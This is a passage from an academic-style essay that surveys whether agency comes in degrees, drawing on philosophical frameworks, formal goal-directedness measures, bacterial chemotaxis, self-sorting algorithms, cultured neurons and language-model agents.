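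Longin proposes a "discrete scale", with the inclusive definition at the bottom, the strict one at the top and other sets of criteria in between. One candidate for the middle is a minimal theory of mind, which psychologists use to explain how young children and apes keep track of what others believe. Suppose Anna puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the ball to a box. An observer who registers where Anna last came across the ball can predict that she will look in the basket, even without a concept of belief. Longin thought engineers would have to design an AI system specially to make such predictions. Language models have since solved many written versions of the problem, although nobody designed them for it.

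Each level of Longin's scale has its own entry conditions, so the scale is a series of thresholds. The order of the levels also needs a defence, because it would rank a chatbot that can work out where Anna will look above a solitary animal that hunts, hides and looks after itself but pays no attention to what others believe. Longin gives a reason for wanting something between the two standard definitions, but no reason to think that understanding others makes something more of an agent than looking after itself does.

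### A minimum with degrees above it

Agency could have an exact minimum and also come in degrees, as speeding does. Where the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, someone driving at 49 is not speeding, while people driving at 55 and 90 both are, the second far more than the first. If agency is like this, the threshold view and the degree view are each partly right.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, takes a position of this kind about AI assistants. Ferreira holds that an agent needs five things:

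- perception of its situation;
- standing intentions;
- a way of judging what matters now and why;
- constraints on what it may do;
- feedback that changes its later behaviour.

A system that completely lacks even one of these is not an agent, however capable it is. Above this minimum, agency varies with how fully each is present. A thermostat falls below the minimum because its trigger is fixed and it never judges whether heating the room matters. Ferreira contrasts this with an assistant that notices an alarm from its user's work, a burst of messages about a school event and a sign that the user has not moved for hours. The assistant has to decide which to mention now and which can wait. If one of the messages said that the user's child was on the way to hospital, the assistant's priorities would change.

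Ferreira's minimum does not set a sharp boundary, because each element only has to be present "at least in part". For example, some heating controllers delay heating when electricity is expensive, and it is unclear whether weighing comfort against cost in this way is a partial judgement about what matters or no judgement at all. Agency could therefore have borderline cases near the minimum and differences of degree above it.

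Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, instead place the minimum at an organism's basic life processes. They hold that there is no life without agency, because even these processes are the organism's own activity. Above this they describe further levels, including directed behaviour, more flexible directed behaviour, and the ability to follow preconceived goals. Ferreira's assistant is not alive, so on this view it lacks even the lowest level. A bacterium probably fails Ferreira's test, because it has no standing intentions. Both theories set a minimum with degrees or levels above it, but different things count as agents under each.

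### Several dimensions and no single scale

In the Quanta Magazine essay, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell objects to people treating definitions of agency as fixed criteria for sorting things into agents and non-agents, and says that agency is not that kind of phenomenon. *Naturalising Agent Causation*, which he wrote with Henry Potter in 2022, explains the idea more fully and gives eight criteria for agency, including persisting over time, being active without outside prompting, and working as an integrated whole.

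A swimming bacterium illustrates integration. Its swimming depends both on a pathway biologists know, which leads from its food receptors to its flagellum, and on the state of its metabolism, which changes how that pathway responds. The same trace of food can therefore have different effects. Potter and Mitchell think that integration is greater in animals with brains, where even activity in the visual areas depends partly on how the animal is moving.

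They treat all eight criteria as dimensions and expect systems to have different "agency profiles", strong in some respects and weak in others. This works well for integration and activity from within, which plainly vary, but badly for indeterminacy at the smallest physical scale. They argue that the laws of physics leave the next state of *any* system partly open, so a stone has this indeterminacy too. They also call integration necessary for the kind of causation that agents have. If it is necessary and comes in degrees, a critic can ask how much is necessary, which is the threshold question Mitchell wanted to avoid.

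Profiles also make it harder to say that one thing is more of an agent than another, because they give only a partial order. If each scores higher on a different dimension, ranking them depends on how much weight each dimension gets.

The same thing happens with the four test cases. The scores below, from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot), are illustrative rather than measured.

| | Self-maintenance | Adaptability | Planning | Independence of goals |
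|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bacterium | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Old bank program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Language-model agent | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The bank program gets 1 for self-maintenance because it can restart a failed task, and 1 for planning because it works out the order of each night's tasks. The language-model agent gets 1 for independence of goals because it chooses its own intermediate steps, although a user sets the overall task.

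One system ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. The thermostat therefore ranks below the other three systems, and the bank program ranks below the language-model agent. The bacterium cannot be ranked against the language-model agent, because it scores higher on self-maintenance and independence but lower on adaptability and planning. It also cannot be ranked against the bank program, which has a little planning while the bacterium has none.

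Adding up the scores would rank the systems, but it would give every feature equal weight. The bacterium and the language-model agent would then tie at 8. Counting planning double would put the language-model agent ahead, 11 to 8, while counting self-maintenance double would put the bacterium ahead, 11 to 9. The thermostat would rank last under any choice of positive weights.

The comparison between the bacterium and the bank program is much less even. The bank program ranks higher only if planning counts more than six times as much as each of the other features. For anyone who denies that arranging the night's tasks is planning, the program's planning score is 0 and the bacterium ranks higher outright.

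The list of features matters as much as the scores. If "keeps a room at a steady temperature" is added to the list, the thermostat scores higher than the bacterium on that feature, and the two can no longer be ranked. That feature has nothing to do with agency, but people who propose more plausible lists also have to explain why their features belong there. Levin's spectrum of persuadability puts everything on one line, but this does not remove the difficulty, since a language-model agent appears at several points on the line.

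### Autonomy, goals, agency and open-endedness

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) construct a partial order from how systems are organised, which does not require scores. They begin with a diagram of a living system that makes its own parts, senses its surroundings and responds to them. They then remove relations from the diagram until only a single chemical reaction remains, in which A turns into B. One organisation ranks below another if the higher one has all of the lower one's relations and more.

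At one stage the diagram splits into two pieces. Neither contains the other, so neither ranks higher. In one, earlier products affect later reactions, which gives the system a kind of memory, but the system does not produce everything that drives its reactions. In the other, two processes keep each other going.

López-Díaz and Gershenson use this approach to separate four conditions that other writers often run together:

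- *Autonomy*: the system has organisational closure, although it takes in matter and energy from outside.
- *Goal-directedness*: the system's activity favours conditions that keep it going, and makes up for disturbances that threaten them. A target that a designer has chosen does not count.
- *Agency*: the system adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of what might happen, using an internal organisation that it produces and maintains itself. A thermostat fails because engineers decided what it senses, what it controls and what counts as success.
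- *Open-endedness*: the system can change the range of things that it is able to do or respond to, for example by developing a new sense, instead of only choosing among existing options.

They refuse to place living and non-living systems on a single scale because a system can meet some of these conditions without meeting others. A virus has descendants and takes part in evolution, but depends on a cell to regenerate its parts. A machine can pursue an assigned goal without being autonomous. Over time, a lineage may skip a stage, lose a feature its ancestors had, or come to rely on a host for it. The order therefore shows which relations an organisation has, not when it appeared or how complex it is.

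On the biological route that most interests López-Díaz and Gershenson, goal-directedness builds on autonomy, agency builds on goal-directedness, and open-endedness comes last. This part of their order looks very much like a series of steps, with viruses and machines on side routes. A bacterium would presumably be on the main route. A language-model agent plans further ahead than any bacterium, but people build and maintain everything it uses to sense and act, so at present it would be on a side route. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not rule out artificial agents, provided they maintain themselves in the required way.

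Potter wanted ways to measure the dimensions of agency, and López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several. One estimates how far a system makes its own "interpreters", the parts that connect signals to their effects. Researchers would weight each interpreter by its importance to the system's survival. The score is the weight of the working interpreters that the system maintains itself, divided by the weight of all its interpreters. A cell with three working interpreters, weighted 5, 3 and 2, that maintains only the first two itself would score (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8.

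López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend reporting the evidence for each part separately, because a single total combines different kinds of evidence. They warn that no one measure is enough. For instance, an engineered control system may link sensing and action very closely but depend on its makers for all its parts. They present the measures as a plan for research and have not yet used them to compare a bacterium with a machine.

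### Degrees of agency and degrees of what precedes it

A threshold theorist can accept almost all of this partial order. López-Díaz and Gershenson call some simple chemical systems "proto-agential", meaning that they have some of the conditions from which agency can develop, but deny that they are agents. The threshold theorist adds that having some of these conditions does not make a system partly an agent.

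The philosopher Samir Okasha raises a related doubt in the Quanta essay. He says that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. Plasticity comes in degrees, but if a scale of agency measures only plasticity, biologists already have a word for what it measures. If agency is more than plasticity, defenders of the scale have to show that the rest also comes in degrees.

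The comparison with a bridge fits features that are useless until they are complete. Self-maintenance may be one of these, at least in a given environment, since a protocell that replaces its membrane too slowly will disappear. But an animal that can plan one step ahead already benefits, and one that can plan three steps ahead benefits more. If planning and adaptability are part of what makes something an agent, then at least some of the variation in these abilities is variation in agency itself.

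The threshold theorist can still object that differences in planning are only differences in skill. A grandmaster plays chess far better than a beginner but is not *more* of a chess player. This is true because anyone who plays chess at all is a chess player. But agency is usually defined as a capacity, and people can have more or less of a capacity, as they can of strength or eyesight. A person who can pursue a goal for years despite setbacks has more capacity to act towards goals than a toddler who forgets a toy as soon as it is out of sight. This is a good reason to accept that agency comes in degrees among clear agents, but it leaves open whether a bacterium or a language-model agent is an agent at all.

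## Formal measures that compare agent and mechanical descriptions

Several computer scientists have tried to use calculations instead of arguments to decide what counts as an agent. Most of them start from Dennett's idea that we can ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it. Their measures differ depending on what they compare these goal-based predictions with.

### The agent-or-device calculation

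Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent usually picks whichever output best serves a goal. An observer watches the system and works out how probable its moves would be on each description. M_d is their probability if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might be following. M_g is their probability if it is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. If the observer began by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

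P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The tests use a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the only goals the observer considers. A triangle moves up, down, left or right. Described as a device, it can respond only to its own last move and to whatever is in the cell in front of it. Described as an agent, it usually takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, but sometimes makes a mistake.

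To see where the numbers come from, suppose the triangle is in a long corridor, already moving right. The red balloon is at the right end and the other three are at the left end. The triangle then moves right ten more times.

1. If it is a device, it is in the same situation every time: its last move was to the right and the next cell is empty. The observer doesn't know the rule, so the first move to the right has a probability of 1/4. After seeing that move, the observer raises the probability of another to 2/5, then to 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. Multiplying these ten fractions gives M_d = 1/286.
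2. If it is an agent that wants the red balloon, each move is the only best one. The observer doesn't know how reliable the agent is, so the first correct move has a probability of 1/2, the next 2/3, and so on up to 10/11. These multiply to 1/11.
3. An agent that wanted any other balloon would have made ten mistakes in a row. This is so improbable that the other goals add almost nothing. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so M_g is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.
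4. P(agent) is therefore (1/44) ÷ (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87.

Now suppose there are two balloons at each end, and the triangle steps right, left, right, left, for ten moves. The rule "do the opposite of your last move" explains this perfectly. It covers two situations, which each occur five times, and the probability for each is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56. M_d is therefore 1/56 × 1/56 = 1/3,136. Whichever balloon the triangle might want, five of its moves are correct and five are mistakes. That sequence of correct moves and mistakes has a probability of 1/2,772. Each mistake was also one of three possible wrong moves, which multiplies the result by (1/3)⁵, or 1/243. M_g is then 1/673,596, and P(agent) is about 0.005.

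The answer depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. The second triangle's goal might be to stay in the middle of the corridor, but that goal is not on the observer's list. In the first case, if the observer had considered 26 balloons with only one on the right, M_g would have been 1/286 and P(agent) exactly one half.

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on several longer paths:

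| What the triangle did | P(agent) |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Almost 0 |
| Followed the walls | Almost 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 0.999 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Almost 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | Almost 1 if agents may change goals, almost 0 if not |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

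These results mostly match what a person would say. The inefficient route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule would have led there. But the formula only compares the two descriptions with each other, so it can give a high probability to the better one even when both are bad. The random path had a 0.92 probability of being a device's, although both descriptions predicted its moves slightly worse than blind guessing would have.

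P(agent) is a degree of belief that the system is an agent, not a degree of agency. In the corridor with one balloon on the right, it rises from 0.5 after one move to 0.87 after ten and 0.95 after twenty, only because the observer becomes more confident. A threshold theorist can therefore use this calculation without accepting that agency comes in degrees.

In principle, the observer could consider every rule that a computer can follow, giving more weight to shorter programs. But some of those programs contain a planner that works out the best moves for a given goal, so any agent would also count as a device whose program is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for long computations as well. Everything may then start to look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the computation its planning requires. They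 would compensate by penalising complicated goals more heavily. These adjustments are reasonable, but someone has to choose them, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, an observer might wrongly conclude that its goal is to reduce the flow of water. Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. The rock would stay as it was if someone widened the pipe, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

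Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3, so it should try to go right.

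If the experimenters then start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should switch to going left. If they instead leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, it should also start trying to go left, because that will usually take it right. The mouse passes the test if it switches in both cases after a chance to discover each change, for example through repeated trials.

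Further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it works under certain assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice available. The algorithm can fail when two agents share a goal. In one example, a robot helps a human satisfy the human's preferences, and the algorithm classifies the two as a single agent.

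A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in cold weather even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, for programs that learn from rewards, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, because it no longer adapts.

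Language-model agents seem to be an exception to this rule about finished programs. Their weights are usually fixed, but if a user tells one that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may change its plan immediately. If a biologist reversed the motor that drives a bacterium's tail, however, the bacterium would tumble when it should swim on. It probably would not correct the problem, although natural selection might eventually do so in its descendants. The causal test could therefore count the language-model agent as an agent and exclude the bacterium, while theories of organisational closure imply the opposite.

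### Scoring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a continuous measure, which they thought fitted Dennett's gradual view of agency better. In their version of the example, the mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and there is no ice. They calculate a score as follows:

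1. They choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. They work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence, from useless to perfect. At each level they assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible.
3. They find the level that best predicts what the mouse really does.
4. They take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's choices, and subtract the logarithm for random guessing.

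Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as regular and just as unlikely to be an accident.

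A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Multiplying the value of every outcome by the same number doesn't change the score, so the mouse doesn't become more goal-directed if cheese is worth two points instead of one.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world in which a program has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. Scores fell towards 0 as they made the program's moves more random. The score of a program that played perfectly also fell, from 37.8 to 18.9, when they enlarged the target from one square to four. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it, because more behaviours would succeed.

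This makes it doubtful that the score measures how much of an agent something is. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal instead of acting at random. Longer tasks provide more evidence. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time would score about 1.9 over ten separate choices, while a mouse that always goes towards it would score only 0.69 on a single choice. Comparisons between systems therefore make sense only if the task is the same.

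The measure also compares goals with random behaviour, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare them with rules. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating would get the maximum of 0.69 per choice, the same as the perfect mouse. A system whose behaviour fits a goal can therefore score highly even if a mechanical description fits it just as well.

Like the agent-or-device calculation, the score depends on what the researcher decides to measure. Any system that behaves consistently can get the maximum score for the "goal" of doing whatever it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. A system may also get a misleadingly low score because its real goal involves something the researcher did not think to measure. Two almost identical programs can get very different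 scores if one early difference sends them to different parts of their environment.

### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

For Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, such choices are unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency, mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that nobody can apply any of them without first making a choice that the system itself does not settle:

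- *A boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *Being the source of one's actions.* Whether an analysis finds that a system originates its actions depends on which variables it includes. Kenton and colleagues admit this about their own algorithm. If they leave the real goal out of the model, the algorithm identifies the goal's immediate causes as goals instead.
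- *A goal.* Every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.
- *Adaptation.* A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

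They call the four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical for now, since they have not defined frames mathematically or explained how to choose among them.

Kagan and colleagues reply that this makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That consequence is unwelcome, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Their own distinction between Class II and Class III also seems to require such a choice.

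The consequence may not follow, either. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, because they don't depend on how anyone looks at the passenger. Similarly, it could be an objective fact that a thermostat adapts in one sense of "adapt" but not in another. Abel and colleagues still need a rule for converting agency from one frame to another. Physicists have such a rule for speed, but nobody has one for agency. Calling the choice of frame "arbitrary" also goes further than the argument supports, because a frame in which rocks have goals is much less useful than one in which they don't.

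### Counterexamples to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. Much of their case consists of variations on the mouse and the cheese:

- *No cheese.* If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that is searching hard looks the same as one that is wandering about.
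- *A stone that craves cheese.* A stone cannot move, so it too does as well as it possibly could.
- *A black hole.* If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach it behaves no differently from one that moves at random.
- *Two mice.* If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

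The first three cases do little to undermine MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because it gives a score of 0 whenever the system's choices make no difference to the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone. They think the result for the black hole depends on how the model is set up, but if reaching the black hole is the only goal, all choices are equally good and the score is 0. The mouse with no cheese is a harder case, because it may want cheese very much and still score 0. The measure can therefore fail to detect a goal that a system has. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none.

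The two mice create a practical problem because the standard diagrams assume only one decision-maker. Methods from game theory can handle several, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what researchers can measure, but a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to calculate.

Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to stop another mouse from eating it. All of these goals would lead to the same run. Researchers can separate some of them by experiment, for instance by offering bread as well, but finer distinctions will always remain untested. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can in principle identify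 an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and that its behaviour carries over perfectly to new environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. This is weak evidence about larger systems. Sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here, and the programs were given only raw weights, whereas Anthropic's circuit tracing also uses a model's activity and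 interventions on it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's position is milder than their title suggests. They are open to treating the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions, and they do not think the measures are fundamentally misguided. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

### Several interpretations of one machine

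*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) offers a middle position between "objective" and "in the eye of the beholder". The paper asks when someone can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs, and it requires the supposed beliefs to update on new information according to Bayes' rule. An interpretation either meets this condition or doesn't, but one machine may have several interpretations that do.

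A simple example is a counter that goes up by one for each head and down by one for each tail. Someone could interpret it as working out which of two coins it is observing, one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads a third of the time. Each head then doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, so if the odds start even, a reading of 3 means odds of 8 to 1. But the coins could equally well land heads three quarters and one quarter of the time, in which case each head triples the odds and the same reading means 27 to 1. Nothing in the counter's workings favours either interpretation.

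Nobody can consistently interpret the counter as estimating the bias of a coin that might have any bias, because three heads in three tosses and 103 heads in 203 tosses both give a reading of 3 but should lead to very different estimates. So the observer can choose only among the interpretations that the machine's workings allow. Virgo and colleagues add that information from outside the machine, such as what its designer intended, might settle the choice.

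Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the approach to goals. They check whether a system's physical behaviour is consistent with its holding certain beliefs and acting optimally on them. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' calculation, this check doesn't compare how well two descriptions predict behaviour, so it doesn't penalise the agent description if a simple rule works just as well.

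### Usefulness as evidence of real agency

The philosopher Christian List defends the view that agency is real. Dennett sometimes treated the success of the intentional stance as what makes something an agent, but List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats it as evidence of agency. Physicists believe in gravity because they can explain so much by assuming that it exists. Similarly, in List's view, if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, and especially if we cannot explain it well otherwise, we have evidence that it really is one.

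List's view makes better sense of the probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate. If being an agent just means that the agent description works better, an observer who has compared the two descriptions can be uncertain only about how the system will behave in future. On List's view, the observer can still be uncertain whether the system is an agent, and the rock in the pipe is a case of misleading evidence.

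List argues that a goal-level description identifies what makes a difference to behaviour. This is a reply to the objection, which Dennett imagined someone making about the time-sharing system, that people need to talk of goals only because they cannot follow billions of calculations. If someone raises an arm to vote "yes", the intention to vote "yes" explains the action better than the exact state of every neuron. The arm would have stayed down without the intention, but it would still have gone up with the same intention and slightly different neural activity. An observer who recorded only what every neuron did would miss this. The same may be true of a language-model agent, which will usually do something different if a user gives it a different task but may do the same thing after a tiny change to one of its weights.

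Making a difference in this way is not enough for agency. Turning a thermostat's dial also changes what the thermostat does, but an engineer can explain the thermostat just as simply without mentioning goals. By List's standard, the dial is therefore poor evidence that the thermostat is an agent.

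## Tests of goal pursuit in cells, simple programs and language models

Biologists understand how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food (chemotaxis) almost as well as engineers understand a thermostat, so they can compare goal-based and mechanistic explanations of chemotaxis in detail.

### A bacterium swimming towards food

*E. coli* cannot steer, but it can move towards food without locating it. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random direction. When the concentration of food around it is rising, it waits longer before tumbling, so its runs towards the food last longer. Suppose it swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. After one run each way, it has moved 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, a net gain of 10 micrometres, or about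 five times its own length.

In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested whether such bacteria compare the concentrations of a chemical at the two ends of their bodies or compare the present concentration with an earlier one. They quickly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative, into a solution that contained more of an attractive chemical, spread evenly so that no direction was better than any other. The bacteria still swam smoothly for a while. After a sudden drop in concentration, they tumbled. The bacteria were responding to change over time, which requires a memory.

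The cell's memory consists of methyl groups attached to the receptors on its surface. When food molecules bind to these receptors, an enzyme attached to them becomes less active. This enzyme normally activates a small protein, CheY, which makes the cell's motors reverse and the cell tumble, so the cell tumbles less often when the enzyme is less active. Another enzyme then slowly adds methyl groups to the receptors, which brings the first enzyme back to its usual activity. The number of methyl groups reflects the food concentration some seconds ago, the amount of bound food reflects the concentration now, and the difference controls how often the cell tumbles.

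This mechanism also explains the bacterium's mistakes. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest and ignores some that it can. Someone who assumes it is looking for food will predict its behaviour wrongly in these cases, while someone with a list of its receptors will predict it correctly. The mistakes do not prove that the bacterium has no goal, since people like artificial sweeteners and still seek food. The goal-based description is much shorter than the mechanical one and good enough to predict where most of the bacteria in a dish will end up, although someone who knows the mechanism can predict that too.

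### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for goal pursuit in a system too simple to have undiscovered parts. They used standard methods for putting a list of numbers in order. Normally one program moves all the numbers, but in this study each of 100 numbers moved by its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if it is smaller, and with its right neighbour if it is larger. The list ends up in order, although each swap depends only on the two numbers involved and not on the whole list.

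The researchers then made up to three of the numbers faulty, or "frozen". A frozen number never starts a swap. Other numbers can move some frozen numbers but not the rest. The self-moving versions finished with fewer numbers out of order than the ordinary versions did.

Some of the results can be predicted without mentioning goals. With one, two and three immovable numbers, bubble sort finished with an average of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 errors, meaning numbers smaller than the one before. Numbers can swap only with their neighbours, so they can't get past an immovable number, and those on each side of it are sorted separately. The largest number on the left and the smallest on the right end up next to the immovable number, which is probably smaller than the first and larger than the second. Each immovable number should therefore produce slightly fewer than two errors on average, as the researchers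 found.

Their most striking claim is that the lists show "delayed gratification", a temporary move away from a goal in order to do better later. They measured how sorted a list was by the percentage of numbers that were larger than the one before, counting the first number as correct. When this percentage fell and then rose again, they calculated

delayed gratification = (rise − fall) / fall

For example, a fall of 10 points followed by a rise of 12.4 gives 0.24, which was the average for bubble sort with no frozen numbers. With one, two and three frozen numbers, the average rose to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37. Zhang and colleagues took this trend as evidence that the backtracking was not just random. They thought it especially remarkable because the rules include no step for checking whether a swap has helped.

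However, whether a list moves away from its goal depends on how one measures the distance. Here is a list of four numbers sorting itself:

| List | Numbers larger than the one before | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

By the researchers' measure, the first swap is a setback, and the later recovery gives a delayed gratification of (50 − 25) / 25 = 1. But if we count every pair of numbers that is in the wrong order, including pairs that are far apart, each swap brings the list closer to being sorted. This is true of any list, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. Bubble sort makes only swaps of this kind, with or without frozen numbers, so by this measure it never has a setback. The same is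 true of insertion sort, the only other method in which delayed gratification increased with the number of frozen numbers.

The increase does not require problem-solving either. Frozen numbers change which swaps are possible and in what order they happen, which can raise the average without any number detecting an obstacle. Similarly, a river always runs downhill but may flow away from the sea for a while, and it does this more in hilly country.

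I don't think the term "delayed gratification" is justified here. A child who shows it leaves one marshmallow on the table to get two later, but bubble sort moves a number whenever an improvement is available.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed numbers that followed different rules, and found that numbers with the same rule gathered together for a while, although none of the rules includes this. When they mixed bubble sort with selection sort, 72 percent of neighbours matched at the peak, compared with 65 percent in a control where both groups followed the same rule. Their data suggest that this happens because numbers using selection sort need fewer moves and reach their places first. The clustering supports Levin's view that simple algorithms can surprise the people who write them, but a process can be surprising without pursuing a goal.

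### Neurons that learned a version of Pong

In the video game Pong, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The neuroscientist Brett Kagan, who later helped to devise the three-class test for agency, led a team that connected living neurons to a simplified version of the game. *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of the work, describes how the team grew about a million brain cells from rodent embryos or human stem cells on a grid of electrodes. Signals to one region of the culture indicated the ball's position, and activity in another region moved the paddle. The electrodes delivered a brief, regular signal after a hit and several seconds of irregular signals after a miss. The team expected this feedback to improve the culture's play because of a theory that neurons reorganise themselves to make their input more predictable.

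*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022) reports that the cultures appeared to learn within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions. Further experiments showed that feedback about the results of the paddle's movements was important, so it is unlikely that the cultures improved merely because electrical stimulation made them more active.

A simpler explanation is that irregular signals disrupt whatever connections produced the miss, while regular signals leave connections unchanged. The network would then keep changing until it happened to reach an arrangement that produced hits. The homeostat, a machine the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, worked similarly. When its readings went out of bounds, it changed its settings at random until the readings were back within bounds. This explanation doesn't require such a system to represent a ball or want to win.

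This explanation is close to the team's own theory. Under both, the neurons should learn to miss the ball if the experimenters gave regular signals after misses and irregular ones after hits. If they did, hitting the ball would be the experimenters' goal, and one could attribute to the neurons at most a tendency towards predictable input.

The word "sentience" in the title caused most of the dispute. Kagan's team defined it as responsiveness to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, which does not imply feelings. A bacterium meets this definition, since its methyl groups adapt its response to what its receptors detect. Most readers would take the title to mean much more. In 2023 Fuat Balci and a large group of other scientists objected that the results did not justify talk of sentience or intelligence, and the team defended its definitions in reply. *Dynamic Network Plasticity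 and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later comparison of the cultures with programs that learn from rewards, uses the milder phrase "simple biological intelligence".

### Willingness and capability in language models

A language model that does a task badly may be unable to do it well, or it may not be using the ability it has. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness does not separate the two cases. For example, it gives a low score to a clumsy mouse that badly wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the cases by asking eight models to stack virtual blocks.

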